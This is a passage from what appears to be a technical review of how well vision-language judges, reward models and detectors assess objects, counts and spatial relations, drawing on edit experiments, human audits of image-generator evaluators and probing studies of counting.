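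The program then edits the scene in two ways. A target edit, such as moving R to the other side of E, makes "E is left of R" false. An irrelevant edit, such as reshaping an object that the task doesn't use, leaves it true. The program rechecks every step after each edit, because an edit can make one step false without affecting another. For example, an earlier step that says "C points to D" stays true after R moves. Each solution also comes in two wordings with the same meaning, such as "E is left of R" and "R is right of E".

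Each base scene has versions with one, three and seven distractor objects, and each version has an original image and the two edited images. Each of these nine images has a correct solution and one with an error, both in two wordings, for a total of 36 solutions per scene. The benchmark has 2,700 base scenes and 384,516 labelled steps.

The steps fall into four groups. Spatial steps concern position, containment, overlap and whether one object is between others. Comparison steps concern lengths, areas, chart values and counts of objects that meet a condition. Ordering steps rank objects, and graph steps follow arrows or connections. The scores are balanced accuracies, so random guessing scores 50%.

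| Evaluator | Spatial | Comparison | Ordering | Graph | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (judge) | 57.6% | 59.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B (judge) | 57.7% | 62.2% | 56.4% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| MM-PRM-8B | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| URSA-RM-8B | 49.0% | 51.8% | 53.6% | 47.1% | 50.3% |
| VisualPRM-8B | 55.8% | 67.3% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | 61.2% | 66.2% | 55.9% | 65.1% | 62.3% |

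Process reward models exist to check steps, yet two of the four score at chance and VisualPRM-8B does no better overall than two ordinary judges of about the same size. Its 58.6% is also less useful than it may sound. An evaluator with that balanced accuracy preserves only about 17% of a true difference between two models. (RelPRM, which Gui and colleagues trained on scenes from the same program, reaches 68.4%.)

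A model that scores 50% may still have some information about the relations. Balanced accuracy depends on the pass mark, so a model that scores true steps slightly above false ones still gets 50% if all the steps fall on the same side of it. MM-PRM-8B is within a point of 50% in every group, as it would be if it gave nearly every step the same verdict. A ranking test like the one with 100 questions could show whether the pass mark is badly placed or the model can't detect the relations.

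Wording also seems to matter. One part of the benchmark uses phrasings that Gui and colleagues kept out of their training data. All four baselines that score above chance did 3 to 6 points worse on these phrasings than on new scenes with the standard ones. None of the four had trained on either set, so the held-out phrasings are probably harder, although the two parts also use different scenes. Either way, an evaluator's accuracy on "left of" may not carry over to other ways of saying the same thing.

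These experiments used small models to judge drawings of shapes, arrows and charts. They show that evaluators can fail on relations even when the correct answer is certain and the scene is simple, but they don't give error rates for photographs or for larger judges.

### Frontier judges and harmless edits

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) ran edit experiments on four much stronger judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote answers to 600 questions about images and then inserted errors, and human annotators checked that each error deserved a lower score. Among the 1,253 harmful edits, 105 replace an object with a similar one, 83 add invented details, 90 change a spatial relation and 86 change a number. One edit changes strawberries on a tablecloth to raspberries.

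Some of these edits change more than one fact. One example of an invented detail adds both a lit pedestrian signal and a red shopping bag to a street scene, and one spatial edit rewrites several sentences about where a cardboard tiger stands. If anything, larger edits should be easier to catch.

The experiment also includes 473 harmless edits, such as paraphrases, that shouldn't affect the score. The table shows how often an edit had no effect when the judges had a plain prompt without a rubric. The judge scored each version separately in the single-answer test and chose between the two versions in the comparison.

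| Judge | Single answer, harmful edit | Single answer, harmless edit | Comparison, harmful edit | Comparison, harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 43.4% | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 47.8% | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 43.1% | 22.8% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6% | 50.0% | 14.3% | 14.0% |

Khan and colleagues count harmful edits that had no effect as failures, and conclude that comparison is the more reliable method. The results for harmless edits weaken this conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its score after 58.4% of harmful edits and 56.9% of harmless ones, so a changed score is almost no evidence that the edit introduced an error. The judges may be better than these figures suggest, because the measure counts any change in the score, whether up or down. Harmful edits could mostly lower scores while harmless ones raise some and lower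 others.

The comparison has a similar problem. When the edit was harmless, the right verdict was a tie, but the judges' verdicts showed no effect in only 13% to 18% of pairs. If they usually preferred the original in the other pairs, some of their apparent skill at spotting errors is really a preference for unedited text. A better measure would be how much more often a judge marks down harmful edits than harmless ones.

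Some failures have little to do with vision. In a third test, the judges had the correct answer as a reference and could have found the error by comparing the two texts. The four judges still gave a perfect score to between 15.1% and 21.8% of the answers with errors. More reasoning reduced failures when judges scored single text answers, but generally increased them when they compared answers.

Gemini 3 Pro Image introduced errors into good images made from prompts, for example by swapping an object, changing the number of objects or moving one. Judges scoring one image at a time with a plain prompt gave the edited image the same score as the original for 46.2% to 54.8% of all harmful edits. When comparing the two images, they failed to choose the original in 31.5% to 36.1% of pairs. Asking them to judge qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately reduced this to between 17.7%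 and 25.9%.

These averages cover many kinds of error, and only 257 of the 1,844 harmful image edits swap, add, remove or move an object. For text answers, Khan and colleagues report that errors in visual details, which include objects and relations, were among the hardest to catch in single-answer scoring. They group number errors with mistakes about causes and procedures, so their results don't give a separate failure rate for counts. Changing the number of objects in a photograph tests counting more directly, and edited photographs can make a model miscount.

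### Images that judges should ignore

Judges also change their verdicts when nothing relevant has changed. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *It's Not What the Image Shows* using MIST, a set of 200 English sentences that each contain a phrase with both a literal and a figurative meaning, such as "kicked the bucket". The judge labels the phrase on a four-step scale from fully figurative to fully literal, and is instructed to rely on the sentence alone and ignore any image. Each judge labelled every sentence three times, once without an image, once with an image of the meaning used in the sentence, and once with an image of the other meaning.

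Across thirteen judges, adding the matching image changed 20.5% of labels, and adding the opposite one changed 19.4%. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed only 11.6%. Adding an image changed about 10% of GPT-5.2's labels, the smallest share of any judge, and about 40% of the labels from the much older Qwen2-VL-7B.

When a judge gave different labels with the two images, the labels shifted towards the meanings the images showed only 37% of the time. This instability did not show in overall accuracy. The judges agreed with the human majority on 54.4% of labels without an image, 53.7% with the matching image and 54.7% with the opposite one.

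MIST's labels concern the meaning of sentences, so it contains no false claims about objects for a judge to accept or reject, and its results don't show that judges misread images. Every image illustrates one meaning of the phrase, so the experiment doesn't test whether an unrelated picture would have the same effect. Omar and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes. No person labelled the same sentence twice, so there is no measure of how often people change their labels to compare with the models' results.

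A single edited pair is weak evidence. If an irrelevant image can change a fifth of a judge's labels, a small rise from 0.924 to 0.963 on one triangle could come from an incidental effect of the wording. The total of 64 out of 100 is much harder to explain that way, because incidental effects should help the correct version about as often as the false one.

### Naming the error

Asking a judge to say what is wrong with an answer partly avoids this problem, since a judge that changes its verdict at random will rarely name the right error. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges this way on answers written for blind and low-vision people, who often can't check a claim for themselves. The questions were about video clips of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands manipulating objects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted one of twelve kinds of failure into a correct answer and left the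 rest of the answer intact. The judge saw the frames, the question and the answer, and could name up to two failures. Its response counted as correct if it included the inserted failure.

When an answer contained two failures, the judge had to name both. In a separate test, the judge chose between the correct answer and a version with one failure. It saw each pair in both orders and succeeded only if it chose the correct answer both times.

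| Judge | One failure, named | Two failures, both named | Correct answer chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6% | 20.6% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9% | 15.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 3.7% | 27.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.0% | 3.4% | 34.9% |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 23.1% | 2.8% | 34.8% |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 21.6% | 2.4% | 32.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 14.9% | 1.2% | 22.7% |
| Random choice | about 17% | about 1.5% | 25% |

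The last row is the baseline for a random judge that never declares a tie, assuming all twelve kinds of failure are equally common. The smaller models do poorly against that baseline. Qwen3-VL-8B chose whichever answer came second in both orders for 50.5% of the pairs, so its verdict depended more on position than on content.

Two of the twelve kinds of error cover object-level claims. One includes which objects exist, how many there are and what state they are in, and the other covers positions and spatial relations. Neither was among the three kinds that stayed hardest for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were leaving out important visible information, contradicting an earlier statement, and answering confidently when the image was too unclear. A model can detect a contradiction from the text alone, so the difficulty isn't purely visual here either. The results also don't separate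 existence errors from counting errors, because both belong to the same kind.

Identifying the type of failure is harder than noticing that something is wrong, and the categories overlap. If an answer tells a blind walker that the stairs are on the left when they are on the right, "spatial error" and "safety violation" are both reasonable diagnoses, but only the failure the researchers inserted counts as correct. Two of the researchers checked 200 edited answers and found the intended failure in 94.8% of them and an unintended one in 6.8%. Labeling errors are too rare to explain most of GPT-5.4's misses, though overlapping categories could explain some.

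An answer's length can also affect a judge's choice. Zhao and colleagues paired correct answers with padded versions that were over 100 characters longer but had the same meaning. MiniCPM-V4.5-8B chose the padded version in 80.3% of pairs, while GPT-5.4 did so in 2.9%. Adding an invented object usually makes an answer longer, so a judge like MiniCPM-V4.5-8B may choose the false version because of its length.

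GPT-5.4 also preferred its own answer to the reference answer in 94.2% of pairs. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as self-preference, but the two answers differ in wording, length and content, and GPT-5.4's answer may sometimes have been better. Inserted failures avoid that ambiguity but are less realistic. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that natural mistakes may be subtler and more varied, and that several may occur together, so a judge's error rate on edited answers may differ from its error rate on answers that models actually produce.

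## Human audits of evaluators on generated images

Image generators make many mistakes, so researchers can test evaluators on generated images without inserting errors. A generator takes a prompt such as "three apples, the cup left of the plate" and returns an image that may not match it. People label whether the image matches the prompt, and an audit compares their labels with the evaluator's output.

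### How evaluators score a picture against its prompt

For this prompt, GenEval counts the apples its detector finds and compares the centres of the cup and plate bounding boxes. If one apple is half hidden behind another, the detector's confidence in it may fall below the threshold, and GenEval would then count two apples instead of three and fail a correct picture. A lower threshold would include that apple but might also count a red ball as an apple.

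Comparing objects' centres also causes errors. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of prompts with and without negation, adapts GenEval's position rule to use the objects' outlines instead of their boxes. Its code takes the horizontal distance between the two centres, subtracts 0.075 times the objects' combined width, and divides the result by the straight-line distance between the centres. A cup counts as left of a plate if its centre is on that side and the result exceeds 0.45.

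Suppose the plate is 400 pixels wide and the cup is 100. If their centres are level and the cup's is 140 pixels to the left, the result is (140 − 37.5)/140 = 0.73 and the picture passes. But the plate extends 200 pixels to the left of its centre, and the cup reaches only 190 pixels to the left of that same point, so the cup may well be standing on the plate. If the cup's centre is instead 100 pixels to the left and 250 pixels lower, the result is 0.23 and the picture fails, although the half-circle rule of Lee and colleagues would count the cup as left of the plate.

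Box centres can't be used to check whether one object is behind another, because they contain no information about distance from the camera. A cup behind a plate usually appears higher in the picture, but so does a cup on a shelf above it. Elfatairy and colleagues therefore estimate depth with a separate model and compare the parts of the two objects that face each other. When the difference in depth is too small, their code assigns no relation, so "the cup is behind the plate" fails and "the cup is not behind the plate" passes. Of the negated depth statements that passed, 55.5% did so only because the code had found no relation.

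TIFA would instead ask a VLM "Are there three apples?" and "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" This may handle the half-hidden apple better, but the VLM can answer "yes" because the question suggests the number. VQAScore asks a single question, so a picture with two apples may still score highly because it matches most of the prompt, and the score doesn't show which requirement failed. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person hits a drum covered in sand. VQAScore gave the only correct image of five 0.909, but scored two incorrect ones higher, at 0.967 and 0.954.

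### A counting audit with human labels

Li, Wang and colleagues tested detectors and judges on seven counting tasks. Three involve whole objects (cell phones, chairs and traffic lights) and four involve parts of one object (clover leaflets, dresser drawers, power-strip sockets and turbine blades). Each prompt specifies two to six items. Each task has three wordings, for 57 combinations of object, number and wording in all. Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev generated 6,240 images, and an annotator labelled all of them. Most results use 20 images per combination from each generator, or 2,280 in total.

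The annotator decided whether the items in each image could be counted and, if so, how many there were. An image passed only if it was countable and had the requested number. Three annotators labelled a set of 600 images. Each pair agreed on whether an image was countable 90% to 96% of the time, and agreed on the count for at least 98% of the images that both considered countable. The counts are therefore very reliable, and the judgments of countability somewhat less so. All three annotators were authors of the paper.

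An evaluator can disagree with the human labels by miscounting a good image or by giving a plausible count for an image that people reject. Traffic lights caused most of the second kind of disagreement. FLUX.2-dev often drew several signal heads on one pole, and people rejected 456 of its 540 traffic-light images. When Qwen3.5-9B had to give a count for every image, its pass rate on these images was 77 percentage points above the human rate. With clover, the problem was miscounting. People accepted 96% of Qwen-Image's clover images as countable, but Qwen3.5-9B's pass rate was 37 percentage points below the human rate, even when it had labelled examples and could reject images.

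Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples of the three whole objects, with these results:

| Images | People pass | Detector passes | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell phones | 95.0% | 77.5% | −17.5 |
| Chairs | 99.7% | 88.9% | −10.8 |
| Traffic lights | 53.3% | 95.6% | +42.2 |
| All three | 82.7% | 87.3% | +4.6 |

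The overall pass rates differ by less than 5 points, but agreement is barely better than chance (kappa = 0.016). The detector counted the lights correctly in 98.4% of the countable traffic-light images, so its problem there was that it could not reject an image.

Allowing judges to reject images helped some of them. Qwen3.5-27B, given labelled examples, had a pass rate 6.0 points above the human rate when it could only count and 1.1 points below when it could also reject. Its kappa rose from 0.656 to 0.764. But it also rejected some good images, so the share of countable images for which it gave the right number fell from 96.5% to 93.2%. Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller model, also came within 3 points of the human pass rate under the same instructions, but its kappa was only 0.277, so a pass rate close to the human one is weak evidence that an evaluator passes the right images.

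### A reversed ranking

Developers mostly use these scores to compare generators, so an evaluator's errors matter most when they change how the generators rank. Li, Wang and colleagues added a third generator, Z-Image, and scored 1,140 images from each generator with Qwen3.5-4B. The four protocols varied whether the judge had labelled examples and whether it could reject an image.

| Scored by | Z-Image | FLUX.2-dev | Z-Image's lead, in points | Distortion, in points |
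|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.3% | 66.6% | +4.7 | |
| Judge, count only | 72.7% | 77.1% | −4.4 | −9.1 |
| Judge, count or reject | 71.5% | 74.6% | −3.1 | −7.8 |
| Judge, count only, with examples | 71.4% | 77.8% | −6.4 | −11.1 |
| Judge, count or reject, with examples | 68.7% | 72.0% | −3.3 | −8.1 |

The distortion $D$ is the automatic lead minus the human lead. If $A$ is the judge's pass rate and $H$ the human one,

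$$D = (A_{\text{Z-Image}} - A_{\text{FLUX}}) - (H_{\text{Z-Image}} - H_{\text{FLUX}}).$$

For the count-only protocol without examples, this gives (72.7 − 77.1) − (71.3 − 66.6), or about −9.1 points. The error arises because the judge's pass rate was 10.5 points too high for FLUX.2-dev but only 1.4 points too high for Z-Image.

An evaluator that did better than chance and had the same two error rates on both generators would shrink the real gap but could not reverse it. This follows from Collot and colleagues' formula for how much of a real difference survives. The judge's error rates must therefore have differed between the generators. Traffic lights can account for most of the difference. They make up 180 of each generator's 1,140 images, so a pass rate 70 points too high on FLUX.2-dev's traffic lights would raise its overall score by 11 points.

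The reversal disappears when the traffic-light images are left out, because people then rank FLUX.2-dev above Z-Image too. All four protocols use the same small model, so they aren't four independent evaluators. Only one person labelled Z-Image's images. The human ranking might not hold for other counting prompts, since the 95% interval for Z-Image's lead on a wider range of them runs from −4.4 to 14.1 points. The audit shows that an evaluator can reverse a human ranking, but it gives little idea of how often this happens.

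Evaluators are more likely to rank two generators correctly when the gap between them is large. People put Qwen-Image 25.4 points ahead of FLUX.2-dev, and all 20 combinations of five open models and four protocols also ranked it higher. But they measured a lead of only 0.4 to 17.9 points, so an evaluator can rank two generators correctly and still greatly understate the gap between them.

### Stronger judges on the hardest images

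Li, Wang and colleagues also ran two closed models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on clover and traffic lights, the two tasks they considered hardest. Both models received labelled examples and could reject images.

| Images | People pass | GPT-5.5 passes | Claude Opus 4.7 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clover leaflets (240) | 79.6% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Traffic lights (360) | 53.3% | 63.9% | 48.3% |
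| All 600 | 63.8% | 59.5% | 51.3% |

GPT-5.5's overall pass rate is only 4.3 points below the human rate, partly because it passes too few clovers and too many traffic lights, and these errors offset each other. GPT-5.5 gave the right number for 59.9% of the countable clover images, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 57.0%. GPT-5.5's clover counts were too high by about half a leaflet on average. Kappa over all 600 images was 0.522 for GPT-5.5 and 0.432 for Claude Opus 4.7.

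These results come from images chosen to be difficult, so they don't estimate either model's error rate on a simple prompt like "three apples". But the prompts in the main tests include at most six items, and larger numbers are harder to count. On 288 real photographs, four open models gave the exact count an average of 48% of the time for 7 to 10 objects, 25% for 11 to 20, and 11% for 21 to 50. A score from one of these judges for "a dozen apples" would therefore be unreliable.

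### The form of the question

A judge's verdict on an image can change with the question. Qwen3.5-27B's yes/no answers about each possible count sometimes contradicted each other. It rejected every count offered for 13.9% of the dresser images and accepted more than one for 6.7%. For 24.2% of the clover images, it accepted exactly one count, which was wrong. TIFA checks only the number in the prompt, so it would not expose these contradictions.

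The position of example images within the prompt can affect how well a judge performs. Li, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the same examples and instructions through different software settings. Kappa was 0.334 when the example images came before all the text, away from their labels, and between 0.761 and 0.805 when each example was next to its label. Without examples, it was between 0.691 and 0.757. A developer who adds examples through the wrong setting would therefore make the judge much worse, and might blame the model.

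Telling the judge what the picture should show can also bias its verdict. Hayes and colleagues found that, for some kinds of error, VLMs were more likely to call an image correct when they had the original prompt. In their own evaluator, the VLM doesn't see the prompt. For the prompt "three dogs", a language model writes the question "How many dogs are in this image?", the VLM answers from the image, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt.

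Judges are also less reliable when a question contains a negation. To check "a non-wooden bench", an evaluator can ask "Is the bench wooden?" and expect "no", or ask "Is the bench non-wooden?" and expect "yes". The questions are logically equivalent, but all eight judges that Elfatairy and colleagues tested agreed less with people on the negated one. InternVL3.5-38B's kappa fell from 0.70 to 0.53. Qwen3-VL-32B reversed its answer, as it should, for only 77.5% of the negated statements. Evaluators should ask the positive question and invert the answer in code.

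### Colour and relations

Elfatairy and colleagues had three human annotators label each of 600 images by answering a yes/no question about each object and each statement in the prompt. The automated judges answered either these same questions or a single question about the whole prompt.

The table shows Kendall's tau between the evaluator's scores and the share of requirements that people marked as met. Tau compares how two scores rank pairs of images. It is 1 if the two scores agree on every pair and around 0 if they are unrelated.

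| Evaluator | Colour | Size or height | Depth | Direction | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, whole prompt | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, separate questions | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, whole prompt | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, separate questions | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| VQAScore, whole prompt | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
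| VQAScore, separate questions | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Detector-based scorer | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| One annotator against the other two | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Each category has only 100 images, and the intervals are typically 26 points wide, so small differences mean little. But all eight judges did better on colour than on any relation when assessing the whole prompt at once. Part of the gap reflects the task, since the annotators also agreed less on relations, and the relation prompts name one more object on average than the colour prompts.

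Splitting the prompt into separate questions helped the two large judges in every category, with the largest gains on depth. It raised Qwen3-VL-32B's kappa for whole images from 0.48 to 0.74 and InternVL3-8B's from 0.25 to 0.60. It helped VQAScore much less on relations and made its depth result worse. Separate questions prevent a judge from overlooking one failed requirement among several that the image meets, but the judge still has to assess the relation correctly. The comparison somewhat favours separate questions because the human labels came from the same questions.

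Elfatairy and colleagues report the number of errors of each type, so readers can calculate the two error rates. People passed 206 of the 600 images and failed 394.

| Evaluator | False acceptance | False rejection | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, separate questions | 8.1% | 18.0% | 0.74 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, separate questions | 9.6% | 21.4% | 0.70 |
| VQAScore, separate questions | 15.7% | 35.0% | 0.50 |
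| Detector-based scorer | 11.7% | 15.0% | 0.72 |

The detector-based scorer has about 1.2 billion parameters, yet it performs nearly as well as a judge with 32 billion. Its result may be slightly inflated because Elfatairy and colleagues tuned its thresholds on 140 of the 600 images used to evaluate it. All four evaluators reject good images more often than they accept bad ones, so their scores will tend to be too low when most images are good.

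Judges can do much better on simpler relation prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues scored 390 images made from GenEval's position prompts, each of which places one object relative to another. The three Qwen3.5 models agreed with the annotator on 95% to 96% of the images, even when asked a single question about the whole prompt. With one question, Gemma 4 E4B agreed on only 74.6%, slightly above the 72.3% it would have got by passing every image. Its agreement rose to 91.3% when it first checked whether the objects were visible and then judged the relation. For current judges, the difficult relation prompts seem to be those with several statements, negation or depth.

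### Agreement by type of failure

For FineGRAIN, Hayes and colleagues wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 failure types, including wrong counts, wrong spatial relations, misspelled text and distorted anatomy. Five generators each made an image for every prompt, and a person marked whether the image contained the failure. The evaluator used two models from 2024. Molmo-72B examined the image, and Llama3-70B wrote the question and gave the verdict. The evaluator's verdicts matched the human labels 67.4% of the time on average, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore with a pass mark of 0.9.

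These averages are less impressive than they look. People passed about 33% of the images, averaged over the five generators, so an evaluator that failed every image would agree with them about 67% of the time. The failure types with the best results have the same problem:

- Hayes and colleagues describe their evaluator as close to human performance on counting and on long text. But people failed every image in both categories, so these results show only that the evaluator rarely accepts bad images. They give no information about whether it would recognise a correct count.
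- VQAScore did best on matching colours to objects, with 84% agreement. People passed 84% of those images, so a scorer that passed all of them would have done equally well.

The comparison may not cover every image, because Hayes and colleagues mention selecting prompts that at least one generator got right and at least one got wrong. That selection would change these baselines. But no counting prompt could meet that condition, and they still report a result for counting, so at least part of the comparison seems to use the full set. Reporting balanced accuracy for each failure type would have avoided the problem wherever people passed some images and failed others.

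### Why GenEval drifted from human judgement

GenEval's detector and rules have stayed the same since 2023 while generators have improved. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *GenEval 2* that GenEval matched human judgement well when it came out but was wrong by as much as 17.7 percentage points for newer generators. They call this benchmark drift.

Drift can occur even if the detector's error rates never change. In a hypothetical example, a detector rejects 15% of good images and accepts 5% of bad ones. An old generator that gets 40% of its images right scores 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 37%, which is 3 points too low. A new generator that gets 95% right scores 81%, which is 14 points too low, because it produces more good images for the detector to wrongly reject and fewer bad ones for it to wrongly accept. The detector's error rates can also get worse if newer generators draw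 objects in styles or arrangements that were rare in its training photographs.

Li, Wang and colleagues found a similar gap with a different detector. People passed 96.0% of 1,561 Qwen-Image pictures of phones, chairs and traffic lights, while a standard detector trained on COCO passed 82.5%. Choosing a separate confidence threshold for each object reduced the gap from 13.6 points to 3.1. They chose those thresholds on the same images, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones, but much of the gap evidently came from a poor threshold rather than an inability to find the objects.

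GenEval 2 uses harder prompts and replaces the detector with questions to a VLM. Its 800 prompts vary in the number of basic requirements, and one of the most complex describes two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin. The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, takes the probability the VLM assigns to the correct answer for each requirement. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of requirements the image meets, while the geometric mean gives a stricter score for the whole prompt.

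In the apple picture, the requirements could be apples, three of them, a cup, a plate, and the cup to the left of the plate. If the VLM gives each of the first four a probability of 0.95 and the relation 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.78 and the geometric mean is 0.61. If it gives the relation 0.001, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls to 0.24. The VLM rates the relation as unlikely in both cases, so a whole-prompt score based on the geometric mean depends heavily on how low that probability is. A geometric mean of 0.61 also isn't the probability that the picture is correct, which would be about 8% if the five requirements were independent.

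Asking separate questions should make GenEval 2 less prone to drift than asking a single question about the whole prompt, but its VLM can also become outdated. Checking each requirement with specialised tools doesn't eliminate false rejections. The verifier in *EPIC* uses detectors, depth estimates and other tools. GPT-5.6 Sol audited 1,000 of the verifier's decisions on GenEval 2 and another prompt set, without seeing its verdicts. It judged that 91.7% of the requirements the verifier passed were met, but that the verifier passed only 61.8% of the requirements that were met. For requirements about actions and the roles of objects in them, that second figure fell to 36.7%.

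## Studies of why models misjudge objects, counts and positions

Suppose an evaluator accepts "there are three chairs" for the kitchen picture, when the correct count is four because partly visible objects are included. One possible cause is that resizing the picture shrank the visible sliver of the fourth chair to almost nothing. The model may also have registered four chairs internally and still produced "three". It may have answered from a prior expectation, which comes from its training and doesn't depend on the image. Or, if the evaluator is a reward model, it may have learned in training to score an answer's wording and largely ignore the picture.

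Each explanation calls for a different fix, and researchers can't tell from a model's verdict alone which one applies. They have therefore varied the image resolution, examined the models' internal states, and edited pictures so that the familiar answer is wrong.

### Too few pixels

A VLM can't report a detail that its encoder never received. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small objects in large images. When they allowed each image 1,024 to 2,560 visual tokens instead of at most 256, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 82.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 52.9% to 69.6% for InternVL3.5-8B. Step-by-step reasoning with the 256-token limit didn't help either model.

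The size of the effect makes sense, since 256 of Qwen3-VL's tokens cover only 512 × 512 pixels. A 2048 × 2048 photograph has to shrink to a quarter of its width to fit, so an object originally 40 pixels wide covers about a tenth of one token's area. With 2,560 tokens, the object would cover nearly all of that area.

Crowded objects may cause a similar problem. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, suggest that a model may undercount when several objects fall within one patch, because it perceives them as one. They also note that some models cut a large image into smaller pieces, which can put the two halves of an object far apart in the token sequence.

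An encoder can miss the difference between two pictures even when it has enough pixels, so a higher resolution wouldn't necessarily help. Alghisi and colleagues describe an earlier study of CLIP, an encoder used in many VLMs. The study used pictures that look clearly different to people but have similar CLIP embeddings, and many VLMs answered questions about them wrongly.

Resolution is a poor explanation for errors on very simple pictures, though. Alghisi and colleagues asked seven models to count between one and nine identical shapes on a black background. Each shape had its own cell in a 9 × 9 grid, so none overlapped. PaliGemma 2 did best, with 74.9%, and InternVL3 got 52.3%. Both models take images of 448 × 448 pixels, which makes each cell about 50 pixels wide. That is probably enough detail to count the shapes, so the errors must have arisen at a later stage.

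### Counts that the answer contradicts

Li, Fan and colleagues trained probes to score answers using a model's internal state. A probe can also predict a single fact, such as the number of objects. If it predicts the number well on images it didn't see in training, the internal state must contain information about the number, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information. A complex probe may learn to do much of the counting itself, so simple probes provide better evidence.

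El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained probes on four VLMs with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The main images showed one to nine separate objects on a white background. At each layer, one set of probes predicted the true count and another predicted the count the model would give. The probes for the true count, except for a simple linear one, had F1 scores above 80%. InternVL2-1B answered correctly for only 24% to 30% of these images, so its internal state often contained a more accurate count than its answer.

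The probes for the true count reached their best performance in earlier layers than the probes for the model's answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues also found that, among the more complex probes, the two sets relied on almost entirely different directions in the internal state. They conclude that the models represent the correct count but produce their answers from a different part of the internal state.

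The amount of colour in each picture could explain part of this result. The objects were all drawn at a fixed size, so a picture with more objects has more colour and less white. A probe could therefore estimate the number of objects even if the model had not separated one from another.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried to show that the direction found by the probe affects the answer. They took InternVL2-1B's internal state $x$ at one layer and pushed it towards the true count and away from the count the model had given:

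$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \cdot \text{RMS}(x) \cdot \frac{w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{given}}}{\lVert w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{given}} \rVert}.$$

Here $w$ is the probe's weight vector for a count, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and RMS$(x)$ scales the push to the typical size of the numbers in $x$. On pictures with mixed colours and shapes, the push raised accuracy from about 27% to 46%, while pushing in a random direction didn't help.

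This is good evidence that the direction influences the answer, but weak evidence that the model knew it, because the formula contains the true count and the researchers were therefore giving the model the correct answer through its internal state. A better control would push the model towards a wrong number. If the model followed that push just as readily, the gain would show only that its answers are easy to steer.

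A second experiment doesn't have this problem. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained a detector to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was wrong, then told the model to reconsider only the answers the detector flagged. For InternVL2-1B on the same mixed pictures, this raised accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%, whereas telling the model to reconsider every answer lowered it to 23.5%. The internal state therefore contained some usable information about which answers were wrong. The detector made less difference for a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. On CountBench, a set of real images, that model's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 88.6% with the detector and to 89.0% when it was told to reconsider every answer.

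Alghisi and colleagues located the problem more precisely, in the output layer. This layer gives each piece of text $t$ a score $u_t \cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's final internal state and $u_t$ is a list of learned weights. The model is most likely to produce the text with the highest score. Retraining the output layer changes the weights $u_t$ but not $h$, so any improvement must come from information already in $h$.

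They retrained only this layer, using pictures of white shapes and coloured plus signs, and then tested the models on coloured circles, squares, stars and triangles. Accuracy rose by up to 21%. They also report consistent improvements on real photographs. The amount of colour in the picture cannot easily explain these results, because a star and a square of the same width cover different areas, and photographs have no plain background. There is therefore fairly good evidence that models answer simple counting questions less accurately than their internal states allow.

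A model also has to work out which objects to count, so the output layer can't be the whole problem. Alghisi and colleagues asked the seven models to count magenta circles, then added other shapes to the pictures. Average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2% with small red stars and to 36.1% with large red circles, although InternVL3 did better with the stars than without them. Counting the chairs in a kitchen that also has stools presents a similar difficulty.

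### Familiar things with one part changed

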